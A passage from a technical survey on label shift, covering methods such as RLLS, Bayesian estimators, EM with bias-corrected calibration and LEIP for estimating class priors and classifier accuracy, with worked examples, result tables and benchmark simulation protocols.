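where C is the joint confusion matrix, b_i is the change in the share of items labelled i between source and target, and Δ is an upper bound on the sampling error in the matrix. The first term asks the shift to explain the change in predictions, and the second penalizes large shifts.

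Because neither length is squared, the penalty gives the same result as plain inversion while Δ is below the smallest singular value σ. The penalty matters when the error in the matrix is comparable to σ. In the three-class example, σ is about 0.007, while the sampling error of a single large entry is about 0.017 with 500 labelled items.

The error bound for RLLS holds for any sample size and is tighter than the earlier bound by a factor of about k, the number of classes. In practice, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues got better estimates with a penalty only one hundredth as large as the theory suggests, and they treat its size as a setting to tune.

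RLLS then multiplies the estimated shift by a factor λ between 0 and 1. For accuracy, this amounts to a weighted average:

estimated accuracy = (1 − λ) × source accuracy + λ × corrected accuracy

With λ = 0.5 and an otherwise exact correction, the two-score example gives 0.76, halfway between 0.80 and 0.72. A small λ reduces the error caused by noisy ratios but assumes that the priors have changed little.

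The best λ depends on the amount of target data. In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 source images, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues made five of the ten digits rare in the source and all ten equally common in the target. Classifiers retrained without weights did best with very few target images, intermediate values of λ did best with 10 to 500, and the full correction did best with more than 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images in each set, RLLS reduced the error in the ratios by up to a factor of ten for large shifts. They caution that a classifier trained without weights sometimes beat both RLLS and BBSE.

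### Bayesian versions

Regularisation still gives a single estimate without measuring its uncertainty. Ziegler and Czyż instead treat both the priors and the confusion matrix as unknown and calculate which combinations are plausible given the data. The calculation needs only the counts of labelled source items by true and predicted class, and the counts of target items by predicted class. A sampling algorithm then draws many plausible pairs of priors and matrices.

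This method never inverts the matrix. In the example with classes A, B and C, the prior of A varies little across draws, while the priors of B and C vary widely but always sum to about 0.4. Computing Σ_j q_j r_j for each draw would also give a range for accuracy, which would be narrow if B and C had equal recalls and wide otherwise.

The Bayesian method's point estimates had little advantage in most of the simulations. With 1,000 labelled items, 500 unlabelled items and five classes, the method performed about as well as BBSE. It did better when the classifier had fewer output labels than there were true classes, because it could still estimate the proportions of the classes that the labels separated.

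*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) adds a graph that links similar classes, such as cars and buses. The model pulls the priors and error patterns of linked classes towards each other, so estimates for rare classes can draw on data from related ones. Kimura proves that the uncertainty shrinks faster when the graph is better connected, and that the bias from a wrong graph fades as the data grow. Kimura also reports sharper estimates than existing methods on several datasets. However, the assumption that similar classes have similar priors is questionable in small samples, since a street, for example, can have many cars and few buses.

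### Intervals for priors and accuracy

With two classes, a simple formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimated prior as

[s_1(1 − s_1)/m + (1 − q_1)² r_0(1 − r_0)/n_0 + q_1² r_1(1 − r_1)/n_1] / (r_1 + r_0 − 1)²

where m is the number of target items, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of labelled positives and negatives. The three terms in the numerator reflect chance variation in the target predictions and in the two estimated recalls. The denominator magnifies all of them when the classifier is weak.

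In the two-score example with 10% positives, 500 target items and 1,000 labelled items of each class, the standard error of the prior is 4.2 percentage points. The standard error of the accuracy estimate is only 1.9 points, because the two recalls differ by 0.2 and an error in the prior therefore changes accuracy by only a fifth as much. About 85% of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the recall on negatives, so more labelled negatives would help much more than more unlabelled data.

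Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, compared methods in simulations that drew each class's scores from a bell curve. A strong classifier ranked a random positive above a random negative 96% of the time, and a weak one 76%. The table shows results for 50 target items and 100 labelled ones, averaged over 100 runs. The intervals should contain the true prior 90% of the time. Maximum likelihood chooses the priors that make the observed scores most probable.

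| Classifier and true share of positives | Hard inversion: mean estimate | Interval length | Soft inversion: mean estimate | Interval length | Maximum likelihood: mean estimate | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 20% | 20.3% | 28.3 | 20.5% | 25.2 | 20.7% | 24.8 |
| Weak, 20% | 21.4% | 66.7 | 19.3% | 47.2 | 19.6% | 47.1 |
| Weak, 5% | 13.4% | 58.3 | 9.5% | 34.4 | 8.3% | 33.0 |

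The hard version gave the longest intervals of these three methods, especially with the weak classifier. The soft version's intervals were close in length to those of maximum likelihood because it keeps information that the labels discard. With the weak classifier, the intervals were often too long to be useful, although some researchers had argued that a poor classifier is good enough for estimating priors. All three methods overestimated the true share in the last row, where it is near zero. Tasche thinks this is probably because every negative estimate was raised to zero, which pushes the average up.

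It is also possible to construct an interval for accuracy without estimating the priors first. In *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) develop estimators for any average over the target population, including accuracy. These estimators are designed to have the smallest variance that any estimator in a broad class can achieve with large samples.

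### Scores from language-model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge whether another model's answers are correct. The judge is a classifier with the classes "correct" and "incorrect", and the prior of "correct" is the accuracy of the model under evaluation. The share of answers that the judge accepts is a biased estimate of that accuracy. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, this share overestimates accuracies below 75% and underestimates those above 75%.

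Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the two-class formula to this problem, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labelled data, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

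A rival method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has lower variance than inversion when the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution. But its correction is a fixed amount, so it fails under label shift. In the two-score example with 10% positives, it would estimate the prior as 0.36 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.26.

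Inversion fails if the judge's error rates differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared set of error rates, inversion put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The denominator r_1 + r_0 − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting this denominator for every model, along with the difference between models, before trusting a corrected score.

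## Re-estimating priors by expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates the new class priors from the classifier's full set of probabilities for every target item, whereas confusion-matrix inversion uses only label counts or mean probabilities, which lose much of the information in individual items' scores. EM starts with a guess at the new priors, adjusts each item's probabilities to fit that guess, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

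Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed this procedure in 2002, though Ziegler and Czyż credit Peters and Coberly with an earlier version from 1976. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar revived interest in it in 2020 with *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. They noticed that nobody seemed to have compared EM with the newer inversion methods. In their experiments EM usually performed better, but only after they had calibrated the classifier in a particular way.

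### The algorithm

EM is a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the target labels. Let f_j(x) be the classifier's probability for class j, calibrated on the source. The procedure starts with q_j = p_j and alternates two steps. The expectation step multiplies each probability by the current prior ratio and rescales the results to sum to one:

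corrected f_j(x) = (q_j / p_j) f_j(x) / Σ_k (q_k / p_k) f_k(x)

The maximization step averages the corrected probabilities over the target items:

new q_j = mean of corrected f_j(x)

The first formula is Bayes' rule. Under label shift, a given X-ray provides the same evidence for or against pneumonia as before, and only the base rate has changed. If the priors in the formula are right and f_j(x) is the true source probability, the corrected value is the true target probability.

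In the two-score example with 10% positives, 36% of target items get a high score. In the first round the prior ratios are both 1, so the new prior is just the average of the source probabilities, 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.35. In the second round the ratios are 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7 for positives and 0.65 / 0.5 = 1.3 for negatives. The probability of "positive" for a high score falls to

(0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 1.3 × 0.25) = 0.618

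For a low score it falls to 0.071, and the average is now 0.268. Later rounds continue in the same direction:

| Rounds completed | Estimated share of positives | Corrected probability of "positive", high score | Corrected probability of "positive", low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.618 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.524 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.459 | 0.039 |
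| 10 | 0.124 | 0.299 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.259 | 0.016 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.016 |

The estimate converges to the true prior, and the corrected probabilities then match the true frequencies in the target. Convergence is slow because the scores overlap so much. Near the end, each round removes only about 14% of the remaining error, whereas a perfect classifier would need a single round. Stopping early leaves the estimate too close to the source priors. Each round takes little compute, since the amount depends only on the number of items and classes, not on the size of the inputs.

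### The likelihood that EM maximizes

The procedure looks like a heuristic, but it maximizes the likelihood of the target data, meaning the probability of seeing those inputs if the priors were q. Under label shift, the probability of an input x in the target is Σ_j q_j P(x|j). Bayes' rule turns this into

P(x) Σ_j (q_j / p_j) P(j|x)

The factor P(x) does not depend on q, so the best priors are those that maximize

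Σ_i log Σ_j (q_j / p_j) f_j(x_i)

where i runs over the target items. This expression needs only the classifier's outputs and the source priors, so there is no need to model what the inputs of each class look like.

Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave. Each of its terms is the logarithm of a weighted sum of the q_j, which is concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. Any local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, so EM cannot get stuck at a worse solution, and any standard optimizer would reach the same maximum.

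With q for the share of positives, the average log-likelihood in the two-score example is, apart from a constant,

0.36 log(0.5 + q) + 0.64 log(1.75 − 1.5q)

Its slope is 0.36 / (0.5 + q) − 0.96 / (1.75 − 1.5q), which is zero at q = 0.10, where both terms equal 0.6. At that value, the expected share of high scores, 0.30 + 0.60q, equals the observed 0.36. Confusion-matrix inversion solves the same equation, so the two methods agree here. They can differ when a classifier has more distinct scores than labels.

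A concave log-likelihood can still have more than one maximizer. If a classifier gave every item the source priors as its probabilities, all values of q would have the same likelihood. EM would then stay at its starting point, and its estimate would show no change in the priors.

### Averaging the right probability

The corrected probabilities give an accuracy estimate, but there is a trap. In the two-score example, a high score now means a 25% chance of "positive", so the most probable label for such an item has become "negative". Averaging the largest corrected probability for each item gives

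0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.984 = 0.90

This is the accuracy of a different classifier, one that labels every item negative. The existing classifier still labels the high-scoring items positive. To estimate its accuracy, we must average the corrected probability of the label it actually gave:

0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.984 = 0.72

This is the true accuracy. The weighted average of the recalls, Σ_j q_j r_j, also gives 0.72 once EM has found the priors.

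The 0.90 is the accuracy the classifier would have if its owner replaced its labels with the corrected ones, rather than its current accuracy. That replacement may not be an improvement. In the example, it raises accuracy from 0.72 to 0.90 but lowers the average of the two recalls from 0.80 to 0.50, because the corrected labels miss every positive. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) saw the same pattern under extreme label shift in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, where adapting the labels raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall by a significant margin.

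### What goes wrong without calibration

Soft inversion can recover the target prior from distorted probabilities, but EM assumes that each probability is correct. Suppose again that the two-score classifier reports 0.99 for high scores and 0.40 for low ones. Soft inversion still finds the true target prior of 0.10, whereas EM, starting from the true source prior of 0.50, estimates that 100% of the target items are positive.

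It would reach the same conclusion if the target were identical to the source. The distorted probabilities average 0.754 on the source, although only half the items are positive, and EM treats the excess as a change in the population. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, without a shift and with enough data, EM returns the source priors only if p_j is the average probability that the classifier gives to class j on the source. They therefore recommend using that average for p_j instead of counting labels. In the example, if the source prior is set to 0.754, EM finds no change when there is none. When 10% of the target items are positive, it estimates a prior ratio of 0.58 for the positive class, which is better than before but still far from the true 0.2.

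The way the source priors were estimated greatly affected accuracy in their experiment on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that a network graded from photographs of the retina. Healthy images made up 73% of the source and 50% of the target. After temperature scaling on 1,500 images, adapting the network's labels with EM improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points when the source priors came from averaged predictions, but lowered it by 65.3 points when they came from label counts.

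### Bias-corrected calibration

Temperature scaling can make a network less confident overall, but it cannot correct a tendency to give one class too much probability. For the distorted classifier, the temperature that best fits the source labels changes the probabilities 0.99 and 0.40 to about 0.77 and 0.47. The average is then 0.65, still well above the true share of one half.

Alexandari and colleagues add a constant b_j to the score of each class, which gives bias-corrected temperature scaling:

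f_j(x) = exp(z_j / T + b_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T + b_k)

In the example, a temperature of 1.64 and a shift of −1.70 in the score of "positive" relative to "negative" recover 0.75 and 0.125 exactly. Vector scaling also gives each class its own multiplier in place of the shared 1 / T.

Both methods fit their parameters by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation data, which is the average of −log f_y(x) for the true label y. Setting its derivative with respect to b_j to zero gives

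mean of f_j(x) = share of validation items in class j

The fitted probabilities therefore have the right average for every class, and it no longer matters whether the source priors come from predictions or label counts. In the retinopathy experiment, both choices gave the same median improvement of 4.6 points. Because the constants can change which class has the largest probability, an accuracy estimate must still use the labels predicted by the original classifier.

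Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can miss errors that affect EM because it compares confidence with accuracy for the top class only, while EM depends on the probabilities of all classes. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 validation images, vector scaling had a slightly worse expected calibration error than temperature scaling (1.18 against 1.07 percentage points), but under a severe shift it reduced the mean squared error of EM's prior ratios from 0.0094 to 0.0006. Alexandari and colleagues found that negative log-likelihood better predicted which calibration method would help.

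### How EM compared with inversion

The next table shows the median squared error of the estimated prior ratios under the most severe shifts that Alexandari and colleagues simulated. They used 8,000 validation and 8,000 target images for CIFAR-10, and 10,000 of each for CIFAR-100. "Inversion" is the soft version of BBSE, and "regularized" is the soft version of RLLS.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10: EM | Inversion | Regularized | CIFAR-100: EM | Inversion | Regularized |
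|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, calibration hardly affected inversion, but EM had the largest error without calibration and the smallest with it. This pattern did not hold in every test. For mild shifts on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 images, the regularized method had a smaller error (0.073) than EM with bias-corrected calibration (0.088). On the retinopathy images, when 50% were healthy, EM had the smallest error even without calibration.

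None of these experiments tested estimates of the existing classifier's accuracy, but the errors in the ratios limit how wrong such estimates can be. If the source classes are equally common and the recalls are known, the error in Σ_j q_j r_j is at most the root-mean-square error of the ratios times the standard deviation of the recalls. If that standard deviation is five points, the CIFAR-10 mean squared errors of 0.0080 and 0.0002 would put the accuracy estimate off by at most 0.4 and 0.1 points, so either result would be good enough. The choice of method can matter much more with 100 classes. If the recalls had a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimate for CIFAR-100 could be off by up to 20 points with uncalibrated EM and up to 5 with bias-corrected calibration.

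### When EM converges to the true priors

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, give two conditions under which EM's estimate converges to the true priors as the target sample grows. First, the classifier's soft confusion matrix must be invertible, which the inversion method also requires. Second, the classifier must be canonically calibrated on the source, meaning that its whole vector of probabilities, not only its confidence, must match the observed class frequencies.

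The proof treats the vector f(x) as the observed data and ignores the input behind it. Label shift leaves the distribution of f(x) within each class unchanged, and calibration means that the class probabilities given f(x) are f(x) itself. EM therefore maximizes the true likelihood of the observed vectors, even if f(x) differs from P(y|x) for individual inputs. The two-score classifier gives very little information about individual inputs, but it satisfies the calibration condition because its two probabilities are right on average for the items that get them.

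EM can converge to the wrong priors when a classifier is calibrated only for each class separately. Garg and colleagues construct an example with six inputs and three classes. Two of the inputs, for instance, each get a 10% probability for class 1, but the true probabilities are 20% and 0%. Each stated probability for a class is right on average over the inputs that receive it, but the full vectors of class probabilities are wrong. When the true target priors are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, EM converges to about 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08, however much data it has.

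Another of their examples, a classifier with a single confidence level, shows how the error depends on miscalibration. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, the classifier is right on a share r of each, and it always reports confidence c. If the share of class 1 in the target is q, EM's estimate of that share is off by

(2q − 1)(r − c) / (2c − 1)

unless the result would fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With r = 0.8, c = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the error is +0.1, so the estimated prior is 0.2, twice the true value. The error disappears if the classifier is calibrated or if the classes are still equally common. Overconfidence makes EM underestimate the shift here.

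For the general case, Garg and colleagues bound the error in the prior ratios by the sum of two terms. The first comes from the limited target sample and shrinks as 1/√m for m target items. The second is proportional to the calibration error on the source, and more target data do not reduce it. Both terms are larger when the classifier separates the classes poorly.

### Inversion as a coarse form of calibration

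The same theory explains why EM can beat inversion. Suppose we keep only a classifier's labels and assign each example the class frequencies among source examples with the same label. With the malignant and benign images, every image labelled malignant would get a 0.89 probability of being malignant, whether the network had been nearly certain or undecided. These new probabilities are calibrated by construction, so EM can use them, but they contain no more information than the confusion matrix.

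Garg and colleagues tested this combination to find out whether EM's advantage comes from maximizing the likelihood or from using finer probabilities. They simulated shifts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two bell curves, with 100 datasets for each setting. EM with bias-corrected calibration did better than BBSE, RLLS and EM restricted to the confusion matrix in every setting, with a squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The restricted EM performed about as well as BBSE, so the advantage comes from the finer probabilities.

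The true probabilities were known for the bell curves, so they could also be merged into different numbers of bins. The error fell as the number of bins rose. With real data this improvement is limited, because finer calibration requires estimating more values from the same validation labels and can overfit them. A practitioner with few labels may therefore lose little by using inversion.

### Updating the priors one item at a time

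Zhang and colleagues replace the repeated averaging with a procedure they call LEIP. It first accepts the classifier's most confident target predictions and counts their classes. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident, correcting each item's probabilities with the class shares counted so far and adding its most probable label to the count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities of all the items with the resulting shares and uses the shares of the final labels as its estimate of the class proportions.

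The share of predictions accepted at the start equals the classifier's lowest recall on any class. Zhang and colleagues base this choice on the fact that accuracy under label shift is a weighted average of the recalls, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. The two-score classifier, for example, is at least 70% accurate whatever the class proportions. This does not guarantee that the most confident 70% of predictions are all correct, so the method also assumes an accurate classifier that is highly confident about most items.

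Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 random shifts per setting. The table gives mean squared errors of the prior ratios, in thousandths, for the most severe shifts in their main tables. The validation sets had 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for MNIST.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10: LEIP | EM | RLLS | MNIST: LEIP | EM | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 14.06 | 5.27 | 3.29 | 3.20 | 2.29 |
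| Temperature scaling | 7.57 | 9.53 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 3.74 | 2.52 |
| Bias-corrected | 2.07 | 3.16 | 4.66 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 2.58 |
| Vector scaling | 0.78 | 0.89 | 4.07 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 2.71 |

With bias-corrected calibration or vector scaling, LEIP beat EM on both datasets. Without them, RLLS was best, and EM was slightly ahead of LEIP on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues also tried converting the estimated priors to ratios by dividing by counted class shares instead of average predictions. This reduced the errors of uncalibrated EM and LEIP, to 0.30 and 0.25 respectively on MNIST. However, label counts had performed very badly in the retinopathy experiment, so it seems safest to use a calibration with class constants, for which the choice of source priors makes little difference.

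Unlike EM, LEIP is not guaranteed to find the true priors. It counts final labels, so it always puts items with the same probabilities in the same class. In the two-score example with 10% positives, its estimate could only be 0%, 36%, 64% or 100%. LEIP is much better suited to image networks with many distinct scores and few errors, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on those.

### Calibrating for the target without labels

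Prior ratios also make it possible to measure calibration on unlabelled data. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate how often class j occurs among target items with a given score as

(q_j / p_j) × source share with that score and class j / target share with that score

The source share comes from labelled data and the target share from counting scores. For a high score in the two-score example, this gives 0.2 × 0.45 / 0.36 = 0.25, the same value that EM reaches. Comparing these frequencies with the classifier's probabilities estimates its calibration error on the target. LaSCal then searches for the temperature that minimizes this error.

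Popordanoska and colleagues tested the error estimate on microscope images of lymph nodes, some with tumours. The source had five negatives for every positive, and they varied the target from that ratio to four positives for every negative. The estimate stayed close to the error computed with labels at every ratio, though it became more variable as the shift grew. It was too high in small samples, and they suggest that it needs about 4,000 items.

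LaSCal had mixed results as a calibration method. The table shows the calibration error on shifted targets, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks. Amazon is a dataset of product reviews, and iWildCam is a dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps. The EM column uses bias-corrected calibration.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling on source | EM | LaSCal |
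|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

The striking result on CIFAR-100 calls for caution because LaSCal produced a much higher temperature there than the other methods did. Popordanoska and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the optimization. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so average confidence can fall far below accuracy even if the error for individual classes looks small.

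A single temperature is also unsuitable for estimating accuracy because, like the class-specific temperatures discussed earlier, it cannot lower the confidence of a "positive" label to the 0.25 that the two-score example requires. The estimated class frequencies are more useful than the temperature fitted to them, since averaging them for the labels the classifier gave yields 0.72 directly. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that, under label shift, the best recalibration for the target is the best recalibration for the source followed by a correction for the shift. Bias-corrected calibration followed by EM has this form, unlike a temperature alone.

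### Priors from outside the data

Sometimes the new priors are available from another source, and there is no need to estimate them from the classifier's scores. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* builds a procedure for hospitals on this idea. The prevalence of a disease where the classifier will be used can come from medical records or epidemiological studies. The procedure uses it to weight the source examples when recalibrating the classifier, to choose the decision rule, and to estimate performance. The performance measure is expected cost:

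Σ_j q_j Σ_i cost_ij P(ŷ = i | y = j)

where cost_ij is the cost of labelling an item of class j as i. If every error costs 1 and correct labels cost nothing, this is one minus the accuracy Σ_j q_j r_j. Unequal costs allow a missed cancer to count for more than a false alarm.

A later journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), covers 30 medical classification tasks and finds that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely damage calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates. It also reports that prevalences can be estimated accurately from unlabelled deployment data, so a hospital without suitable records can still use the procedure.

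A prior from an outside source may be out of date or describe a different group of patients, and some formulas are less sensitive to such errors than others. Suppose we use a prior of 0.15 in the two-score example, when the true value is 0.10. The weighted average of the recalls is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.73, an error of one point. Correcting the probabilities with the same prior and averaging the corrected probabilities of the classifier's labels gives 0.75, an error of three points, so using the recalls is safer here.

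The scores can also provide a check. A prior of 0.15 implies that 39% of items should get a high score, but only 36% do. Among 500 items, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Among 5,000, it would be more than four standard errors, which would mean that either the outside figure or the source recalls no longer fit the target. Ziegler and Czyż's Bayesian method can combine expert knowledge with the classifier's predictions by starting from a range of plausible priors and using the predictions to narrow it.

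## How benchmarks simulate a change in class proportions

Almost all the experiments on inversion and EM used simulated label shift. Researchers take a labelled dataset, choose new class proportions, draw items class by class to match them, and hide the labels from the estimator. They know the true class proportions of every test set and the classifier's true accuracy on it. How they choose the proportions and draw the items determines how hard the test is, and sometimes which method performs best.

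### Changing one class or a few

The simplest way to simulate a change in class proportions is tweak-one shift, which Lipton and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. It gives one class a share ρ of the target data and divides the remainder evenly among the other classes. With ten classes and ρ = 0.5, the chosen class makes up 50% of the target data and each of the others 5.6%. At ρ = 0.1 the class proportions don't change, and at ρ = 1 the classifier's accuracy equals its recall on the chosen class.

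Knock-out shift changes the source rather than the target, by deleting a fraction δ of one class from the training and validation data. Suppose each set has 20,000 digits, 2,000 of them fives. With δ = 0.5, the fives fall to 1,000 of 19,000, or 5.3%, while they still make up 10% of the target. The prior ratio (target over source) is then 1.9 for fives and 0.95 for every other digit.

Changing the source also changes the data the classifier learns from and leaves fewer labelled items for measuring its recall. With δ = 0.9, only 200 fives are left in the validation set, and the standard error of a 90% recall rises from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Resampling the target changes neither the classifier nor the validation data, so researchers can test one classifier under hundreds of shifts.

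Minority-class shift reduces the shares of several classes at once. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used it by making five of the ten digits rare in the source. If each rare digit makes up 1% of the source, each common digit makes up 19%. With a balanced target, the prior ratio (target share divided by source share) is 10 for the rare digits and 0.53 for the common ones.

Some benchmarks use long-tailed training sets, in which class sizes fall steadily from the most common class to the rarest. If the largest of ten classes has 5,000 images and each class is 60% of the size of the one before, the smallest has about 50. The classes' shares of the training set then run from 40% down to 0.4%. If the test set is balanced, the ratio of test share to training share runs from 0.25 for the largest class to 25 for the smallest. This design usually produces a single, severe shift, and the classes with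 the largest ratios have the fewest training examples.

Some studies instead use nearly balanced training data and a long-tailed target. Moreo discusses Head2Tail, a calibration method for this case. Its developers described the change as covariate shift, but Moreo argues that label shift fits better because only the class priors have changed.

The direction of the change in class proportions can affect whether a method appears to help. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (2026) fitted a combination of models on balanced records of emergency calls. When tested on calls in their natural proportions, the combination lowered overall accuracy at one stage of the call from 24.42% to 23.24% because it moved predictions away from the most common protocol, though the average accuracy per protocol rose.

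### Dirichlet priors

Tweak-one and minority shifts cover only a few of the possible mixes. A Dirichlet distribution produces random ones. To draw from it, one generates a positive random number for each class from a gamma distribution with shape α and divides each number by their total. The concentration parameter α controls how uneven the result is:

| α | A possible draw for four classes | Standard deviation of each share |
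|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.01, 0.00 | 37 points |
| 1 | 0.52, 0.27, 0.15, 0.06 | 19 points |
| 10 | 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.19 | 7 points |

When α is small, one or two classes make up almost all of the examples, and as α grows, the shares become nearly equal. Lipton and colleagues used these three values on MNIST and values from 0.001 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

The effect on accuracy has a simple formula. If the k classes are equally common in the source and the target priors come from a Dirichlet distribution, then across draws

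standard deviation of accuracy = (standard deviation of the recalls) / √(kα + 1)

Suppose ten classes have recalls with a standard deviation of five points. Accuracy typically moves by 3.5 points when α is 0.1, by 1.5 when α is 1, and by 0.5 when α is 10. In the last case, the source accuracy is already an excellent estimate of the new accuracy. A benchmark can therefore have a large shift in class proportions and still be a weak test of accuracy estimation if the classifier does about equally well on every class.

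### The artificial prevalence protocol

Researchers in quantification mostly use the artificial prevalence protocol (APP) to simulate a change in class proportions. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) traces it to work by Forman in 2005, which varied the share of positives over a fixed grid, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, up to 100%. A grid becomes impractical with many classes. In steps of ten percentage points, *QuaPy* (2021), a software library for quantification, counts 11 mixes of two classes and 66 of three. With ten classes, there are 92,378.

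Newer versions therefore draw the priors at random, with every possible mix equally likely. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) describes the protocol in two steps:

1. Draw a list of class shares uniformly from all lists that are non-negative and sum to one.
2. Draw a sample of fixed size, called a bag, from a pool of labelled items so that its classes have those shares.

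For three classes, the first step can use two random numbers between 0 and 1. If they are 0.27 and 0.81, they cut the interval into pieces of length 0.27, 0.54 and 0.19, which become the class shares. A bag of 100 items then contains 27, 54 and 19 from the three classes. Drawing three random numbers and dividing each by their sum would also give valid shares, but it would produce too many balanced mixes.

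Drawing class proportions uniformly is the same as drawing them from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. The severity of the resulting shifts depends on the number of classes. With two classes, one class exceeds 90% in a fifth of the bags. With ten classes, the largest class averages 29% of a bag, and only about 2% of the bags have a class that exceeds 50%.

The severity of the simulated change also depends on the share of positives in the source data. That share changes by 25 points on average when half the source items are positive, and by 48 points when only 2% are. In Moreo's experiments with logistic regression, using the source accuracy as the estimate gave an average error of 2.1 points on the nearly balanced wine-quality data and 32.6 points on a dataset with 2.1% positives, although differences between the two classes' recalls also contribute to such gaps.

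The protocol is meant to test robustness. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the plan for a public quantification contest, adopted it to test methods on priors very different from those in training. But many of these priors would never occur in practice. If the clinic's detector were tested this way, the average bag would have a pneumonia rate of 50%, and only about one bag in twelve would have a rate at or below the 8.3% estimated for January.

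### Natural proportions and changes over time

The natural prevalence protocol avoids implausible class mixes by not altering the class proportions. Researchers draw bags at random without regard to class, or use separate datasets as they are. For example, *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) cites a study that used 11 collections of tweets in their original proportions.

Bags drawn at random hardly test label shift because their class proportions stay close to the pool's. If 10% of the pool is positive, about 95% of 100-item bags contain between 4% and 16% positives, and the source accuracy is a good estimate for nearly all of them. Separate datasets can differ more, but there are too few of them. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* notes that finding 1,000 or more suitable datasets is nearly impossible, so drawing many samples from one dataset is probably the only practical option.

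Studies of online learning, in which data arrive one step at a time, also change the priors over time. A common design fixes two sets of priors, μ and ν, and mixes them with a weight w_t that depends on the step t:

q_t = (1 − w_t) μ + w_t ν

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) uses four patterns for the weight on ν. In the linear pattern, the weight rises steadily from 0 to 1. For example, if μ has 90% positives and ν has 10%, the target has 70% positives a quarter of the way through. In the square pattern, the weight jumps between 0 and 1 at regular intervals, and in the sine pattern it rises and falls smoothly. In the Bernoulli pattern, the weight stays the same with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise switches, so the jumps are irregular.

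In a stream, the experimenter no longer chooses the bag size. An estimator that pools many recent steps has less sampling noise, but its estimate describes a population that has already changed. Lipton and colleagues pointed out this trade-off when they proposed extending BBSE to streams. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) tested constant, steadily changing and periodic priors on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, with periods from 100 to 10,000 steps. A 1,000-step window would completely average out the 100-step cycles.

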